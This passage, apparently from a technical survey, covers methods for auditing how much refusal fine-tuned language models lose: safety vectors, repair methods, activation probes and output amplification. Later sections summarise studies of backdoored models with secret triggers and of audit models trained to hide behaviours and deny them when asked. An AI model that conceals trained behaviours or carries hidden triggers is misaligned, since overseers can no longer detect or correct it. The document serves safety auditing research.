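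The estimate is correct here because the task change is orthogonal to the safety vector. In general, substituting τ = t − λδ_safe gives:

λ̂ = λ − ⟨t, δ_safe⟩ / ‖δ_safe‖²

The true λ is 0.4 in every row of this table.

| Task change t | Observed τ | ⟨t, δ_safe⟩ | Estimate λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | (2.8, −4.6) | 0 | 0.40 |
| (4, −1) | (2.8, −2.6) | 8 | 0.08 |
| (2, −4) | (0.8, −5.6) | −10 | 0.80 |

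The estimate misses most of the loss when the task change points partly along the safety vector, and doubles when the task change points partly the other way. For example, training on customer-service replies may weaken refusal while strengthening the polite style that a chat model's safety vector also contains.

The auditor can't detect overlap between the task change and δ_safe from τ, because every value of λ fits τ with some task change. Least squares gives the λ for which the task change is orthogonal to δ_safe.

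The size of λ̂ depends partly on how far the less safe copy was trained. Training that copy twice as far in the same direction doubles the length of δ_safe and halves λ̂, although the audited model is the same. A λ̂ of 0.4 also does not mean that the model has lost 40% of its refusal behaviour. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) reports a case in which cancelling less than half of a safety correction in the weights undid all of its effect on behaviour.

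### Repairing a model with a safety vector

The split into t and λδ_safe comes from a repair method called RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed. It adds a multiple γ of the safety vector to the fine-tuned model:

θ_ft + γδ_safe = θ_ref + t − (λ − γ)δ_safe

If γ equals λ, the addition cancels the loss and leaves only the task change. However, the researchers never estimated λ. They set γ to 0.5 for every model because that value worked reliably across tasks, so γ does not measure how much safety each model lost.

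They tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained a copy of the model to answer harmful questions, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's. They chose this over subtracting the pretrained parent's weights because alignment usually trains helpfulness and safety together. They made one vector for LoRA and another for full fine-tuning, and used each to repair five fine-tuned models. The table shows the share of harmful answers to CatQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions, as judged by GPT-4. The original model's share was 2.2%.

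| Fine-tuning data | LoRA, before → after repair | Full fine-tuning, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese instructions | 36.0% → 15.0% | 28.9% → 7.1% |
| Hindi instructions | 21.2% → 6.2% | 8.0% → 1.3% |
| English instructions | 33.2% → 13.5% | 34.0% → 9.4% |
| Code | 46.4% → 20.9% | 27.0% → 3.9% |
| Mathematics | 31.1% → 10.5% | 12.9% → 1.8% |

The researchers made the vector using some CatQA questions, which could have made these results look too good. But the repair also worked on HarmfulQA, a benchmark with different topics, where the LoRA models' average fell from 18.2% to 5.9%. The repair lowered task scores by only about 2.4% of their value with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

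If each model had lost exactly half of the safety vector, every repaired model would have returned to about 2.2%. The LoRA model trained on code stayed at 20.9%, so according to the equation it had lost more than half. The fully fine-tuned Hindi model ended slightly below the original rate, so it had lost less than half. Alternatively, the task changes themselves may have affected refusal, in which case the equation leaves out part of the loss.

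### How much of the vector restores refusal?

RESTA suggests a different measure. The auditor adds a multiple γ of the safety vector to the fine-tuned model, increases γ in small steps, and records γ*, the smallest value that brings refusal back to the reference model's level. When Bhardwaj and colleagues increased γ to about 1 in one LoRA model trained on Chinese instructions, safety reached the original model's level and task performance barely changed.

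Finding γ* requires running the prompts again, with the usual checks for over-refusal and incoherent text. γ* measures how much repair a model needs, but fine-tuning may not have removed that much of the safety vector, because adding the vector can restore refusals that were lost for another reason.

For example, suppose the log-odds of a refusal are 4 + 3x − 5y, where x and y are two weights that are both 0 in the reference model, and the safety vector is (1, 0). Fine-tuning raises y to 1 and leaves x unchanged, so the log-odds fall from 4 to −1. λ̂ is 0 because fine-tuning did not move the weights against the safety vector, yet adding 5/3 of that vector restores the log-odds to 4.

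To test for this, the auditor can add the vector to the reference model, which has no lost safety to restore. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did something similar with an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a component taken from extra safety training. The model's refusal rate rose from 87% to 98% on AdvBench and from 81% to 92% on a set of jailbreak prompts. A vector that strengthens refusal in an undamaged model can probably do the same in a damaged one, whatever caused the damage.

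Repair can therefore restore more refusal than the model lost. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present a software library for measuring and repairing lost refusal. They made a safety vector from a model with extra preference training and added that vector to four fine-tuned models. The refusal rates below are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Points lost | Points regained |
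|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 2.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 28.4 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 29.2 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 64.5 | 54.4 |

The three 8B models each regained about 20 points, although one had lost 3 and the others nearly 30. An auditor who estimated each model's loss from the points it regained would conclude that all three had lost about the same amount. The figures come from single runs. They are also the best the method achieved, so the strength of the vector may have differed between models.

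### Keeping only part of the update

Safe LoRA, the method of Hsu and colleagues, treats each layer separately and uses many directions instead of one. For each weight matrix, it takes the matching part of a safety vector, V, normally made from the public chat and pretrained models. It then builds a projection matrix:

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Multiplying the LoRA update ΔW by Ĉ keeps only the part that lies in the space spanned by V's columns. The method replaces ΔW with ĈΔW only in layers where the cosine similarity between the two is below a chosen cut-off. Low similarity in a layer does not necessarily show that safety was lost there.

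This similarity ignores sign. An update that exactly reversed the alignment, ΔW = −V, would lie entirely within the space and get the maximum score of 1, so Safe LoRA would leave it unchanged. For the same update, λ̂ would also be 1, but this would mean that fine-tuning had removed the whole safety vector.

In most of their experiments, Hsu and colleagues used a formula that is about 250 times faster to calculate:

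C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

C also changes the size of the update, so it is not a true projection. If V has strength σ in some direction, C multiplies the update's component in that direction by σ²/‖V‖. Suppose V has strength 0.1 in each of 100 directions. Then ‖V‖ = 1 and every factor is 0.01, so C removes 99% of the update in all 100 directions. The repair could then work largely by undoing the fine-tuning, much as merging back toward the reference does.

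Some of the Safe LoRA results fit this explanation. After LoRA training on purely harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rose from 1.058 to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its score for general helpfulness fell from 6.31 to 4.54 out of 10. Applying Safe LoRA to every layer brought the scores to 1.055 and 6.34, almost exactly their original values, as we would expect if little of the update was left.

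A second experiment is better evidence that the method can restore refusals while preserving the skill learned in fine-tuning. The researchers trained the same model to summarise dialogues, with 100 harmful examples mixed in, and then projected only seven layers. Projection reduced the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase from 45.5% to 8.8%. The summary score was 34% before fine-tuning, 50.7% after it, and 49.8% after projection.

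### A low-rank safety vector

LSSF splits the fine-tuning change into three parts: the task change, a loss of safety, and drift unrelated to either. Zhou and colleagues start with a safety vector like RESTA's and try to remove everything unrelated to safety. They run the safe model on 128 harmful requests with its refusals and record each layer's activity. They then use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in this activity, which define a small subspace for each layer. The method keeps only the part of δ_safe in that subspace, using more directions in layers where the activity is spread more evenly.

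The table compares RESTA with LSSF on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on data with harmful examples mixed in. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 3, so they count all safe answers, not only refusals.

| Task | Task score, fine-tuned → RESTA → LSSF | Safe answers on AdvBench, fine-tuned → RESTA → LSSF |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying news | 0.86 → 0.69 → 0.85 | 4% → 51% → 100% |
| Classifying questions | 0.63 → 0.25 → 0.64 | 4% → 33% → 100% |
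| Answering medical questions | 0.44 → 0.18 → 0.42 | 11% → 91% → 99% |

RESTA did much less damage in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where news accuracy did not fall at all. In the Llama model, however, the full safety vector evidently contained a good deal that interfered with the tasks, and that material would distort λ̂ too. An auditor could use the low-rank version instead. If P projects onto the safety subspace, the estimate becomes:

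λ̂_P = −⟨Pτ, Pδ_safe⟩ / ‖Pδ_safe‖²

This reduces the bias only if ordinary task changes mostly lie outside the subspace. Zhou and colleagues argue that the subspace is separate from general ability. When they added the low-rank component to the unmodified Llama model, its score on a school mathematics test rose from 82.8% to 84.5% and its coding score from 59.2% to 59.4%. The full change from the extra safety training cut the model's instruction-following score from 81.7% to 35.0%, but the low-rank component left it at 81.9%.

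These are good results for a repair method because they show that moving a model in the safety subspace does not harm its other skills. They do not show whether learning other skills moves the model in that subspace, and the estimate depends on this.

### Looking for a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, examined that question in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They built candidate safety subspaces from the weight difference between each chat model and its pretrained parent, and from the difference between the parent and a version they had trained only on safe answers. They then ran four experiments.

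The first compared fine-tuning on mathematics with fine-tuning on harmful answers. For each update, the researchers calculated its "energy" in the subspace, the share of its squared length that the projection keeps:

E = ‖Pτ‖² / ‖τ‖²

For both harmful and useful updates, the energy in the safety directions rose in proportion to the number of directions kept, and it was the same as in random subspaces of equal size. If harmful training mainly changed safety directions, harmful updates should have had more energy there. The safety directions affected behaviour more strongly than random ones, but they strengthened mathematical skill after the useful training as well as harmfulness after the harmful training.

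In the second experiment, 20% of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. The researchers tested whether projections could separate what the model had learned from the harmful data and what it had learned from the mathematics. These are their results for Qwen-2.5 3B when they kept only the part of the update in the leading safety directions.

| Share of directions kept | None (original model) | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | Whole update |
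|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Harmfulness (1–5) | 1.47 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.69 | 1.76 | 1.99 |

Accuracy and harmfulness rise together. With 75% of the directions, the model has 58% of the gain in accuracy and 56% of the gain in harmfulness. Removing the leading safety directions instead lowered both. Compared with removing random directions, this lowered accuracy faster and harmfulness at about the same rate, so targeting the supposed safety directions was no better.

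The third experiment measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped, from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical), without choosing a safety subspace beforehand. If alignment and harmful training acted on the same safety mechanism in opposite ways, their updates should have overlapped most. The largest overlap was instead between the mathematics and harmful updates in the chat models, and between the mathematics and safety updates in the models trained only on safe answers. All the overlaps were greater than expected by chance.

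The fourth experiment compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. Activity on two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more than activity on harmful prompts and mathematics problems did. This is consistent with probes separating harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, because two groups of points can lie in the same subspace but on opposite sides of a line through it.

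Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments undermine the assumption behind λ̂ that a task change can be treated as orthogonal to safety. Their conclusion that safety has no linear subspace of its own goes slightly beyond their evidence, because they used only mathematics as the useful task and did not test LSSF's subspaces, which come from the model's activity on harmful requests rather than from weight differences.

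### Harmful updates that barely touch the safety vector

*AsFT* gives a more direct reason to distrust the estimate. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on between 10 and 500 harmful examples and compared each weight change with a safety vector, which they call the alignment direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.0006. The estimate can also be written in terms of that cosine:

λ̂ = −cos(τ, δ_safe) × ‖τ‖ / ‖δ_safe‖

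Even if training on harmful examples had changed the weights as much as alignment did, λ̂ would be within 0.0006 of zero. An auditor would conclude that this training had removed essentially none of the model's safety.

The researchers instead concluded that alignment gives the weight space a special structure, because the similarity for harmful changes was lower than the 0.0085 average for random changes. However, two independent random directions in 7 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. The much higher figure of 0.0085 suggests that the researchers compared smaller pieces of the model or that their random changes were not centred on zero, so it is a doubtful baseline.

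Their measurements of how far a model's weights can move before it becomes unsafe are more informative. Llama-2 could move about 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a harmful one. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. These models therefore lose safety most easily in directions that this kind of safety vector hardly measures.

*AsFT* uses this result to protect models during fine-tuning by penalising movement orthogonal to the alignment direction. This reduced the average share of harmful answers from 21.5% to 4.1% across training sets with different amounts of harmful data, with no loss of task accuracy. Penalising movement along the alignment direction did not help. But if almost all of an update is orthogonal to one direction, penalising the orthogonal part is close to penalising the size of the whole update. Lisa, which also limits how far the weights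 move, reduced harmful answers only to 14.5%, so the direction may matter too, though the methods differ in other ways.

We should expect a cosine near zero between unrelated changes in so many dimensions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that a random change in n dimensions has only about d/n of its squared length in any fixed subspace of d dimensions. They also argue that this near-orthogonality gives false reassurance, because fine-tuning can start out orthogonal to sensitive directions and then bend toward them, and a small movement in a sensitive direction can do a lot of damage.

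Their alternative is to weight each direction by its sensitivity:

overlap score = τᵀFτ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the reference model's probabilities change in each direction. The researchers estimate it from 100 safe answers. With full fine-tuning of two small models, the score was higher for harmful datasets, and for seemingly benign ones that weakened safety, than for truly benign ones. The exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples selected for their resemblance to harmful data. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness, so it is unsuitable for many of the models an auditor will see. Like Safe LoRA's similarity, it ignores sign, so it would count a change that strengthened refusal as a loss.

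### Comparing the update with a known harmful one

An auditor might instead compare τ with the weight change from a fine-tune known to be harmful. *Safety Offset Learning*, by Wang and colleagues, reports the measurements needed to judge this idea. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 25 steps on four small datasets: two harmful, one ordinary and benign, and one benign but built to weaken refusal. The table shows the cosine similarities between the resulting weight changes, calculated over one type of attention matrix.

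| | Harmful dataset A | Harmful dataset B | Ordinary benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful dataset B | 0.26 | – | – |
| Ordinary benign | 0.29 | 0.11 | – |
| Benign but refusal-weakening | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

If an auditor makes a safety vector by reversing the update from dataset A, and all the updates are equally long, the estimate λ̂ is the cosine similarity with the update from A. It is 0.26 for the model trained on dataset B and 0.29 for the model trained on ordinary benign data, so the benign fine-tune appears to have lost slightly more safety than the harmful one. The refusal-weakening data gives 0.30, almost the same as the ordinary data. In longer runs, however, the average harmfulness on AdvBench, scored from 1 to 5, was 2.82 after training on refusal-weakening data and 1.13 after training on ordinary data.

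All four runs started from the same LoRA initialisation and stopped early, which may have made their updates more alike. To remove what the benign updates had in common, Wang and colleagues also compared only the 5% of weights where the two differed most. On those weights, the refusal-weakening update was more similar to dataset B's update than the ordinary update was (0.13 against 0.04), but the figures for dataset A were still close (0.23 and 0.20). Choosing those weights required a matched benign run on the same source examples, which an outside auditor will rarely have.

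### Why repair is easier than measurement

The repair results and the evidence against a separate safety subspace are compatible. Let S be a refusal score and g its gradient at the reference model. To a first approximation, fine-tuning changes the score by:

S(θ_ft) − S(θ_ref) ≈ ⟨g, t⟩ − λ⟨g, δ_safe⟩

Adding the safety vector repairs the model if it strengthens refusal (⟨g, δ_safe⟩ > 0) and does little damage elsewhere. For λ̂ to measure the loss, the task change must also have no effect on refusal (⟨g, t⟩ = 0) and no overlap with the safety vector (⟨t, δ_safe⟩ = 0).

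RESTA, LSSF and *SafeTune* provide good evidence that safety vectors can strengthen refusal. The evidence for the other two conditions is poor. Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful and harmful updates share many of their main directions, and the *AsFT* measurements suggest that models can lose safety almost entirely through changes that a safety vector does not capture.

Under the same approximation, γ* equals the fall in the refusal score divided by ⟨g, δ_safe⟩, the increase from adding one full safety vector. γ* adds little as a measure of loss, because the auditor has to measure the fall to calculate it, and γ* only expresses that fall in different units. It is useful to a developer who wants to know how much of the vector to add.

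An auditor who still wants to report λ̂ should say how the safety vector was made, report the cosine with it, and repeat the calculation with vectors made from other data. Calculating λ̂ for several harmless fine-tunes of the same reference model would show what values to expect when little refusal has been lost. A λ̂ well above all of these values is a reason to test that model's refusal first, but models with a λ̂ near zero still need testing.

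## Checking the estimate against outputs, activations and known losses

An auditor can compare a refusal curve, or an estimate of how far fine-tuning moved a model against a safety vector, with results from methods that don't build new weights. Each method measures something slightly different, so the results can disagree without any of them being wrong.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it measures |
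|---|---|---|
| Mixing outputs | Both models' logits for every token, and a shared tokenizer | How often a behaviour appears as the difference between the models' outputs grows or shrinks |
| Reading activations | Both models' internal activity on a fixed set of requests | How strongly harmful requests still produce the activity that preceded refusal in the reference model |
| Singular vectors of τ | Both sets of weights, and a large body of text | Which behaviours fine-tuning added |
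| Safety gap | The model with and without its safeguards | How much dangerous help the safeguards hold back |

### Amplifying the difference between outputs

Logit diff amplification extrapolates a model's outputs instead of its weights. The auditor runs both models on the same text and gets a logit from each for every possible next token. The amplified logits are:

z(β) = z_ref + β(z_ft − z_ref)

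The coefficient β interpolates or extrapolates between the two models' outputs, as α does between their weights. Setting β to 0 gives the reference model's output, 1 gives the fine-tuned model's, and values above 1 exaggerate what fine-tuning changed. The auditor samples a token, adds it to the text, and runs both models again, repeating this until the answer is complete. A developer could supply the logits for this without sharing any weights.

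Suppose a model can open its answer only by refusing or complying. If the refusal logit is 6 higher than the compliance logit in the reference model and 4 higher in the fine-tuned one, the fine-tuned model complies 1.8% of the time. At β = 2 the gap is 2 and the model complies 12% of the time, and at β = 3 the gap is zero and it complies half the time. For a single token, the auditor could calculate these rates from the original logits. Amplification is useful for whole answers, where small shifts in many tokens can add up to text that neither model often produces.

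Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes three tests by this interpretability company.

| Model | Behaviour | β | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on data with 5% bad medical advice | Harmful advice about a marriage | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Complying with one harmful request | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
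| A model with a secret trigger | Producing the hidden phrase without the trigger | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The OLMo test, which used a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party, is the closest to an audit of lost refusal. By the end of the run, the model complied with this request in 1 of 100 ordinary samples, so amplification had given an early sign of a loss that sampling the early checkpoint missed. But the test used only this one fairly mild request and had no control. The same amount of amplification might also have produced compliance in a run that left refusal intact.

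Goodfire presents the technique as a way to find behaviours and warns that it would overestimate how common they are. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes it among its investigations of the model's internals.

β is hard to choose. The OLMo test could use 21 only because there had been so little training that the logits had barely moved. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the same coefficient produces a different shift in each fine-tuned model, so it compares models using the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

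Amplification may also make the text incoherent before it brings out a very unlikely behaviour. *Diff Mining* avoids this by comparing the two models' logits on fixed text instead of generating text. At each position it finds the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then counts which tokens recur. After a model was trained on false facts about cake baking, the logits for words such as "cake" rose even in unrelated text. An auditor looking for lost refusal would reverse the subtraction to find tokens that fine-tuning made less likely. These tokens would suggest what to test, but would not show how many requests the model had stopped refusing.

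### Mixing outputs is not mixing weights

Output mixing combines the outputs of two models, while weight mixing builds a third model that computes its own output from the text. In the two-parameter model from the first section, mixing outputs gives the straight-line guesses and mixing weights gives the actual outputs. At a coefficient of 2, output mixing gives −5.68 and weight mixing gives −6.16.

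The two methods always agree at 0 and 1, so agreement there is no evidence for either. They would agree everywhere if the logits were linear in the weights, so an auditor can use the gap between them to measure nonlinearity. The gap is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of θ(1.5) and those of the output mix at β = 1.5, averaged over some fixed text.

If θ(1.5) stops refusing but the output mix still refuses, extrapolating the weights may have disrupted something inside the model that was not visible in the original outputs. If only the output mix stops refusing, fine-tuning has shifted the outputs toward compliance, but moving the weights further does not extend that shift.

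### Estimating rare compliance from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation, a 2026 method, also mixes outputs, but it estimates a rate instead of searching for examples. It needs a second version of the tested model that complies much more often. The less safe version is at β = 0 and the tested model is at β = 1. For each harmful request, the procedure is:

1. Start at β = 0.95 and move toward 0 in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until at least half of them comply.
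2. Turn back toward 1 and sample more answers at each step, up to 100, until none complies.
3. Plot the logarithm of the compliance rate against β and fit a straight line to the points below 50%.
4. Extend the line to β = 1 and read off the tested model's compliance rate.

The fit leaves out higher rates because the logarithm of the rate levels off as the rate approaches its maximum of 100%. Suppose the mixed models comply 30% of the time at β = 0.6, 6% at 0.7 and 1.2% at 0.8. Each step divides the rate by five, so extending the line to β = 1 gives 0.048%, or about 1 answer in 2,100. An auditor who sampled 100 answers from the tested model would have a 95% chance of seeing no compliance.

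Logit path extrapolation's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, using HarmBench requests that the model had refused in all of 100 samples. They then drew 100,000 samples for each request to find out which ones the model ever complied with. The method separated those requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer answers. This is good evidence that it can rank requests by risk, but weaker evidence that its estimated rates are accurate, since a method could rank every request correctly and still make all the rates ten times too low. The straight line was also observed in one pair of models, and no theory guarantees that it holds elsewhere.

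The estimate may be too low if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the tested model gives harmful instructions directly once in a million answers and hides them in a short story ten times in a million. If the less safe version always answers directly, mixing it in makes direct answers more common but not stories. The fitted line then gives an estimate of 1 in a million, when the true rate of harmful answers is 11 in a million. The method would be especially likely to miss fine-tuning that introduces an unusual way of failing.

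An auditor could use this method to find differences between two models that both seem to refuse everything. The auditor would fit one line to the reference model and another to the fine-tuned model, starting both from the same less safe version. If the estimates were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, compliance would have become a hundred times as common, although the refusal rate had fallen by only 0.1 percentage points. Both lines end at real models, so the auditor can check the estimates by sampling more answers. The auditor cannot use sampling in this way to check what θ(1.5) implies about the fine-tuned model. However, the experiments mixed only outputs, so they are not evidence that compliance follows the same straight line when the auditor mixes weights.

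### Reading the loss from activations

Cao and colleagues' probe still detected harmful requests in models that no longer refused them, but its reading just before the answer begins tracks how much refusal a model has lost. Across their 138 fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between the rise in harmful compliance and the probe's remaining separation was −0.87, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order. Among fine-tunes of the same original model, the correlation ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. An auditor can get this reading by running each request through the model once, without generating answers or using a judge.

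The reading cannot replace a refusal rate, because its scale differs between models. Fine-tunes of Qwen3-32B that had lost 11 to 20 points of refusal kept 57–76% of the original separation. Five Gemma fine-tunes kept 42–50%, although their compliance had risen by at most 8 points. An auditor who compared the readings directly would wrongly conclude that the Gemma models had lost more refusal behaviour.

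The reading also changes early. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the median separation had fallen to 50% after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 45%, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. A falling reading might therefore be an early sign of losses to come, but it is much less useful for telling a moderate loss from a severe one. Some of the fall is also unrelated to harm. At the same token, a probe for request length kept 58% of its separation in models with weakened refusal and 72% in the others.

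The probe also helps show which requests a fine-tuned model will answer. Its scores on the fine-tuned model's activations separated answered requests from refused ones fairly well, but its scores on the original model's activations barely did. Most of the newly answered requests therefore hadn't looked borderline before fine-tuning, and an auditor can't pick them out by examining the original model alone.

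Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, turned a similar reading into a score from 0 to 100. They ran the reference model on 11 harmful and 11 harmless requests and subtracted the average activity in one set from that in the other, which gives a refusal direction for each layer. For every related model, they measured the cosine similarity between its activity and these fixed directions, on the harmful requests and on jailbreak versions of them. A model's score depends on d, how far its similarity has dropped from the reference model's, rescaled using other models whose compliance rates they had measured:

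RAS = 100 / (1 + exp[5(d − 0.75)])

The reference model always scores 97.7 because its d is zero. The Llama reference complied with 10.6% of harmful requests and the Qwen reference with 23.6%, yet both get this score, so RAS is not a probability of refusal.

On 18 models left out of the calibration, the correlation between RAS and measured safety was 0.934, and RAS put 83% of pairs in the right order. People had deliberately changed many of these models to refuse less, and such large differences are easier to rank than small ones. Two Llama models in the calibration set had similarities of 0.074 and 0.064 on direct harmful requests, but one complied with 28% of the test requests and the other with 94%. Their jailbreak readings differed more, but still far too little to indicate such a gap.

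A second study gives a reason not to treat similarity to the reference as safety. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained models on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples and trained the model either to imitate the sample answers or to match the original model's logits on them. The table gives their averages for Mistral-7B over three task orders.

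| Model | Similarity to the original refusal direction | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks and sample answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks and original logits | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |

Training on the tasks alone and training with sample answers moved the refusal direction by almost the same amount, but one made the model less safe and the other made it refuse nearly all harmful requests and many harmless ones. The model closest to the original kept most of the original's compliance with harmful requests. An auditor therefore can't infer lost refusal from a rotated refusal direction. These results don't refute RAS, which holds the reference direction fixed instead of extracting a new one from each model.

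A model can also come to refuse through a different mechanism. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed each trained Llama-3-8B model's own refusal direction from its activations. Refusals fell by 71% in the model trained to match the original logits, but by only 6% in the one trained on sample answers.

If the activations have changed but the refusal rate has not, the model may be closer to complying, or fine-tuning may have changed something unrelated at the same point. The probability that a response opens with a refusal can help distinguish these explanations. If a forward model stops refusing just past α = 1 and the fine-tuned model's activations look normal, the auditor should first suspect that the extrapolation caused the change, and repeat the random and harmless controls.

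### What singular vectors can find

The weight difference can also reveal what fine-tuning taught a model, even when the training data are secret. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply singular value decomposition to the change in each weight matrix:

ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each term responds to an input pattern v_i and adds an output pattern u_i, with strength σ_i. The method keeps the 20 strongest terms from each of two matrices per layer and records the range of activation for each output pattern in ordinary conversations. It then flags any text that activates a pattern outside that range.

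The method was tested on models that comply with harmful requests only when a secret trigger is present. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of the triggered answers, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger beforehand, but the trigger has to appear in the monitored text, so an auditor who searches text that doesn't contain it will find nothing.

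Zhong and Raghunathan also ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had another model describe what activated each pattern. The word "refusal" appeared in 5.5% of the descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.6% for OLMo 7B. These are percentages of patterns, so they don't measure how often each model refuses. A topic's share of the patterns also doesn't match its share of the training data. Mathematics made up about 5–8% of the OLMo examples sampled but only 1.5% of the model's patterns, and political content made up 2–4% of the examples but none of the patterns.

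Singular vectors have two further limitations as a measure of loss. First, the strongest terms may not be the ones that affect refusal. If a matrix's change has two terms with strengths of 5 and 1, the first accounts for 96% of its squared size, but the second could be the one that weakens refusal. Second, the signs are arbitrary, because reversing both u_i and v_i leaves the term unchanged. Fine-tuning may therefore have either strengthened or weakened a pattern labelled "refusal", and the auditor has to test the model to find out which.

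*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) keeps only the strongest term of each weight difference and adds it back to the original model. This term may contain a hidden behaviour, while weaker ones may contain the training that taught the model to conceal it. The test models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which built 56 models with 14 known behaviours, such as excessive deference to users. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked.

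In early tests of this truncation, an investigating agent identified the behaviour in 85–98% of attempts when the model had learned it from documents describing it, but in only 18–38% when the model had learned it from example conversations. With a model trained to exploit 52 different biases, the method found nothing until the researchers kept two or three terms, and even then the agent identified only three of the biases.

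As with a forward model, the auditor has to test the fine-tuned model itself to confirm anything found in a truncated model. If truncation suggests a weakness that did not show up in the refusal curve, the test requests probably did not cover it. If the refusal rate has fallen but no singular vector seems related to refusal, the loss may be spread over many small terms.

### Lost refusal and the safety gap

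Lost refusal measures what one fine-tuning run did to a model's answers. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure something else, which they call the safety gap: the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. No suitable public test combines willingness and ability, so they estimate capability by multiplying two scores:

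effective capability = compliance with dangerous requests × accuracy on related technical questions

In the Llama 3 models, accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% in the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% in the 405-billion one. The original models usually complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model, each would lose 90 points of refusal. The safety gap would still be larger for the large model, at about 0.77 compared with 0.50, because it answers more biology questions correctly.

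The product is a rough proxy because the technical questions are harmless multiple-choice ones, and a model that can answer them may still give poor instructions. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning hardly affected accuracy on these questions, but it generally lowered the quality of written answers to harmless trivia by 10 to 30 points. The product does not account for that drop.

An auditor should never report lost refusal as a measure of danger, because a small model can lose almost all its refusals and still be unable to give much dangerous help. A model can also keep all its refusals through fine-tuning and have a large safety gap, if it would be dangerous without them.

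### The missing validation

Testing whether weight extrapolation works requires a set of models whose losses researchers have already measured, and none of these comparisons provides one. The nearest existing example is a series of 13 checkpoints that Huang and colleagues made from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each refusing less than the one before. This table shows every second checkpoint. The alignment score is the average of the two similarities that RAS uses.

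| Checkpoint | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 10.6% | 19.1% | 44.8% | 72.7% | 81.5% | 85.5% | 90.3% |
| Alignment score | 0.238 | 0.126 | 0.002 | −0.078 | −0.116 | −0.133 | −0.163 |

The intermediate checkpoints make the series valuable because they expose errors that a comparison of the two ends would miss. For example, a straight line through the first and last checkpoints predicts that checkpoint 2 answers 33% of harmful requests, but it answers 19%. However, all 13 checkpoints come from one model, and fine-tuning did not produce them, so they can't show how extrapolation performs on ordinary fine-tunes.

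A proper validation also has to predict something other than the lost refusal, which the two checkpoints already give. One good target is how much more refusal the model will lose if the developer trains it for twice as many steps. Another is how often it gives a harmful answer in 100,000 samples. The study could run as follows:

1. Take reference models from several families and fine-tune each on different datasets, for different lengths of time and with several random seeds, so that the losses range from none to nearly complete.
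2. Measure the target for every model with far more prompts than an ordinary audit would use, and check a sample of the labels by hand.
3. Use some of the families to choose the coefficients, the refusal score and the prediction formula, then fix them.
4. For the remaining families, predict the target from the two checkpoints alone, using both refusal rates and token probabilities.
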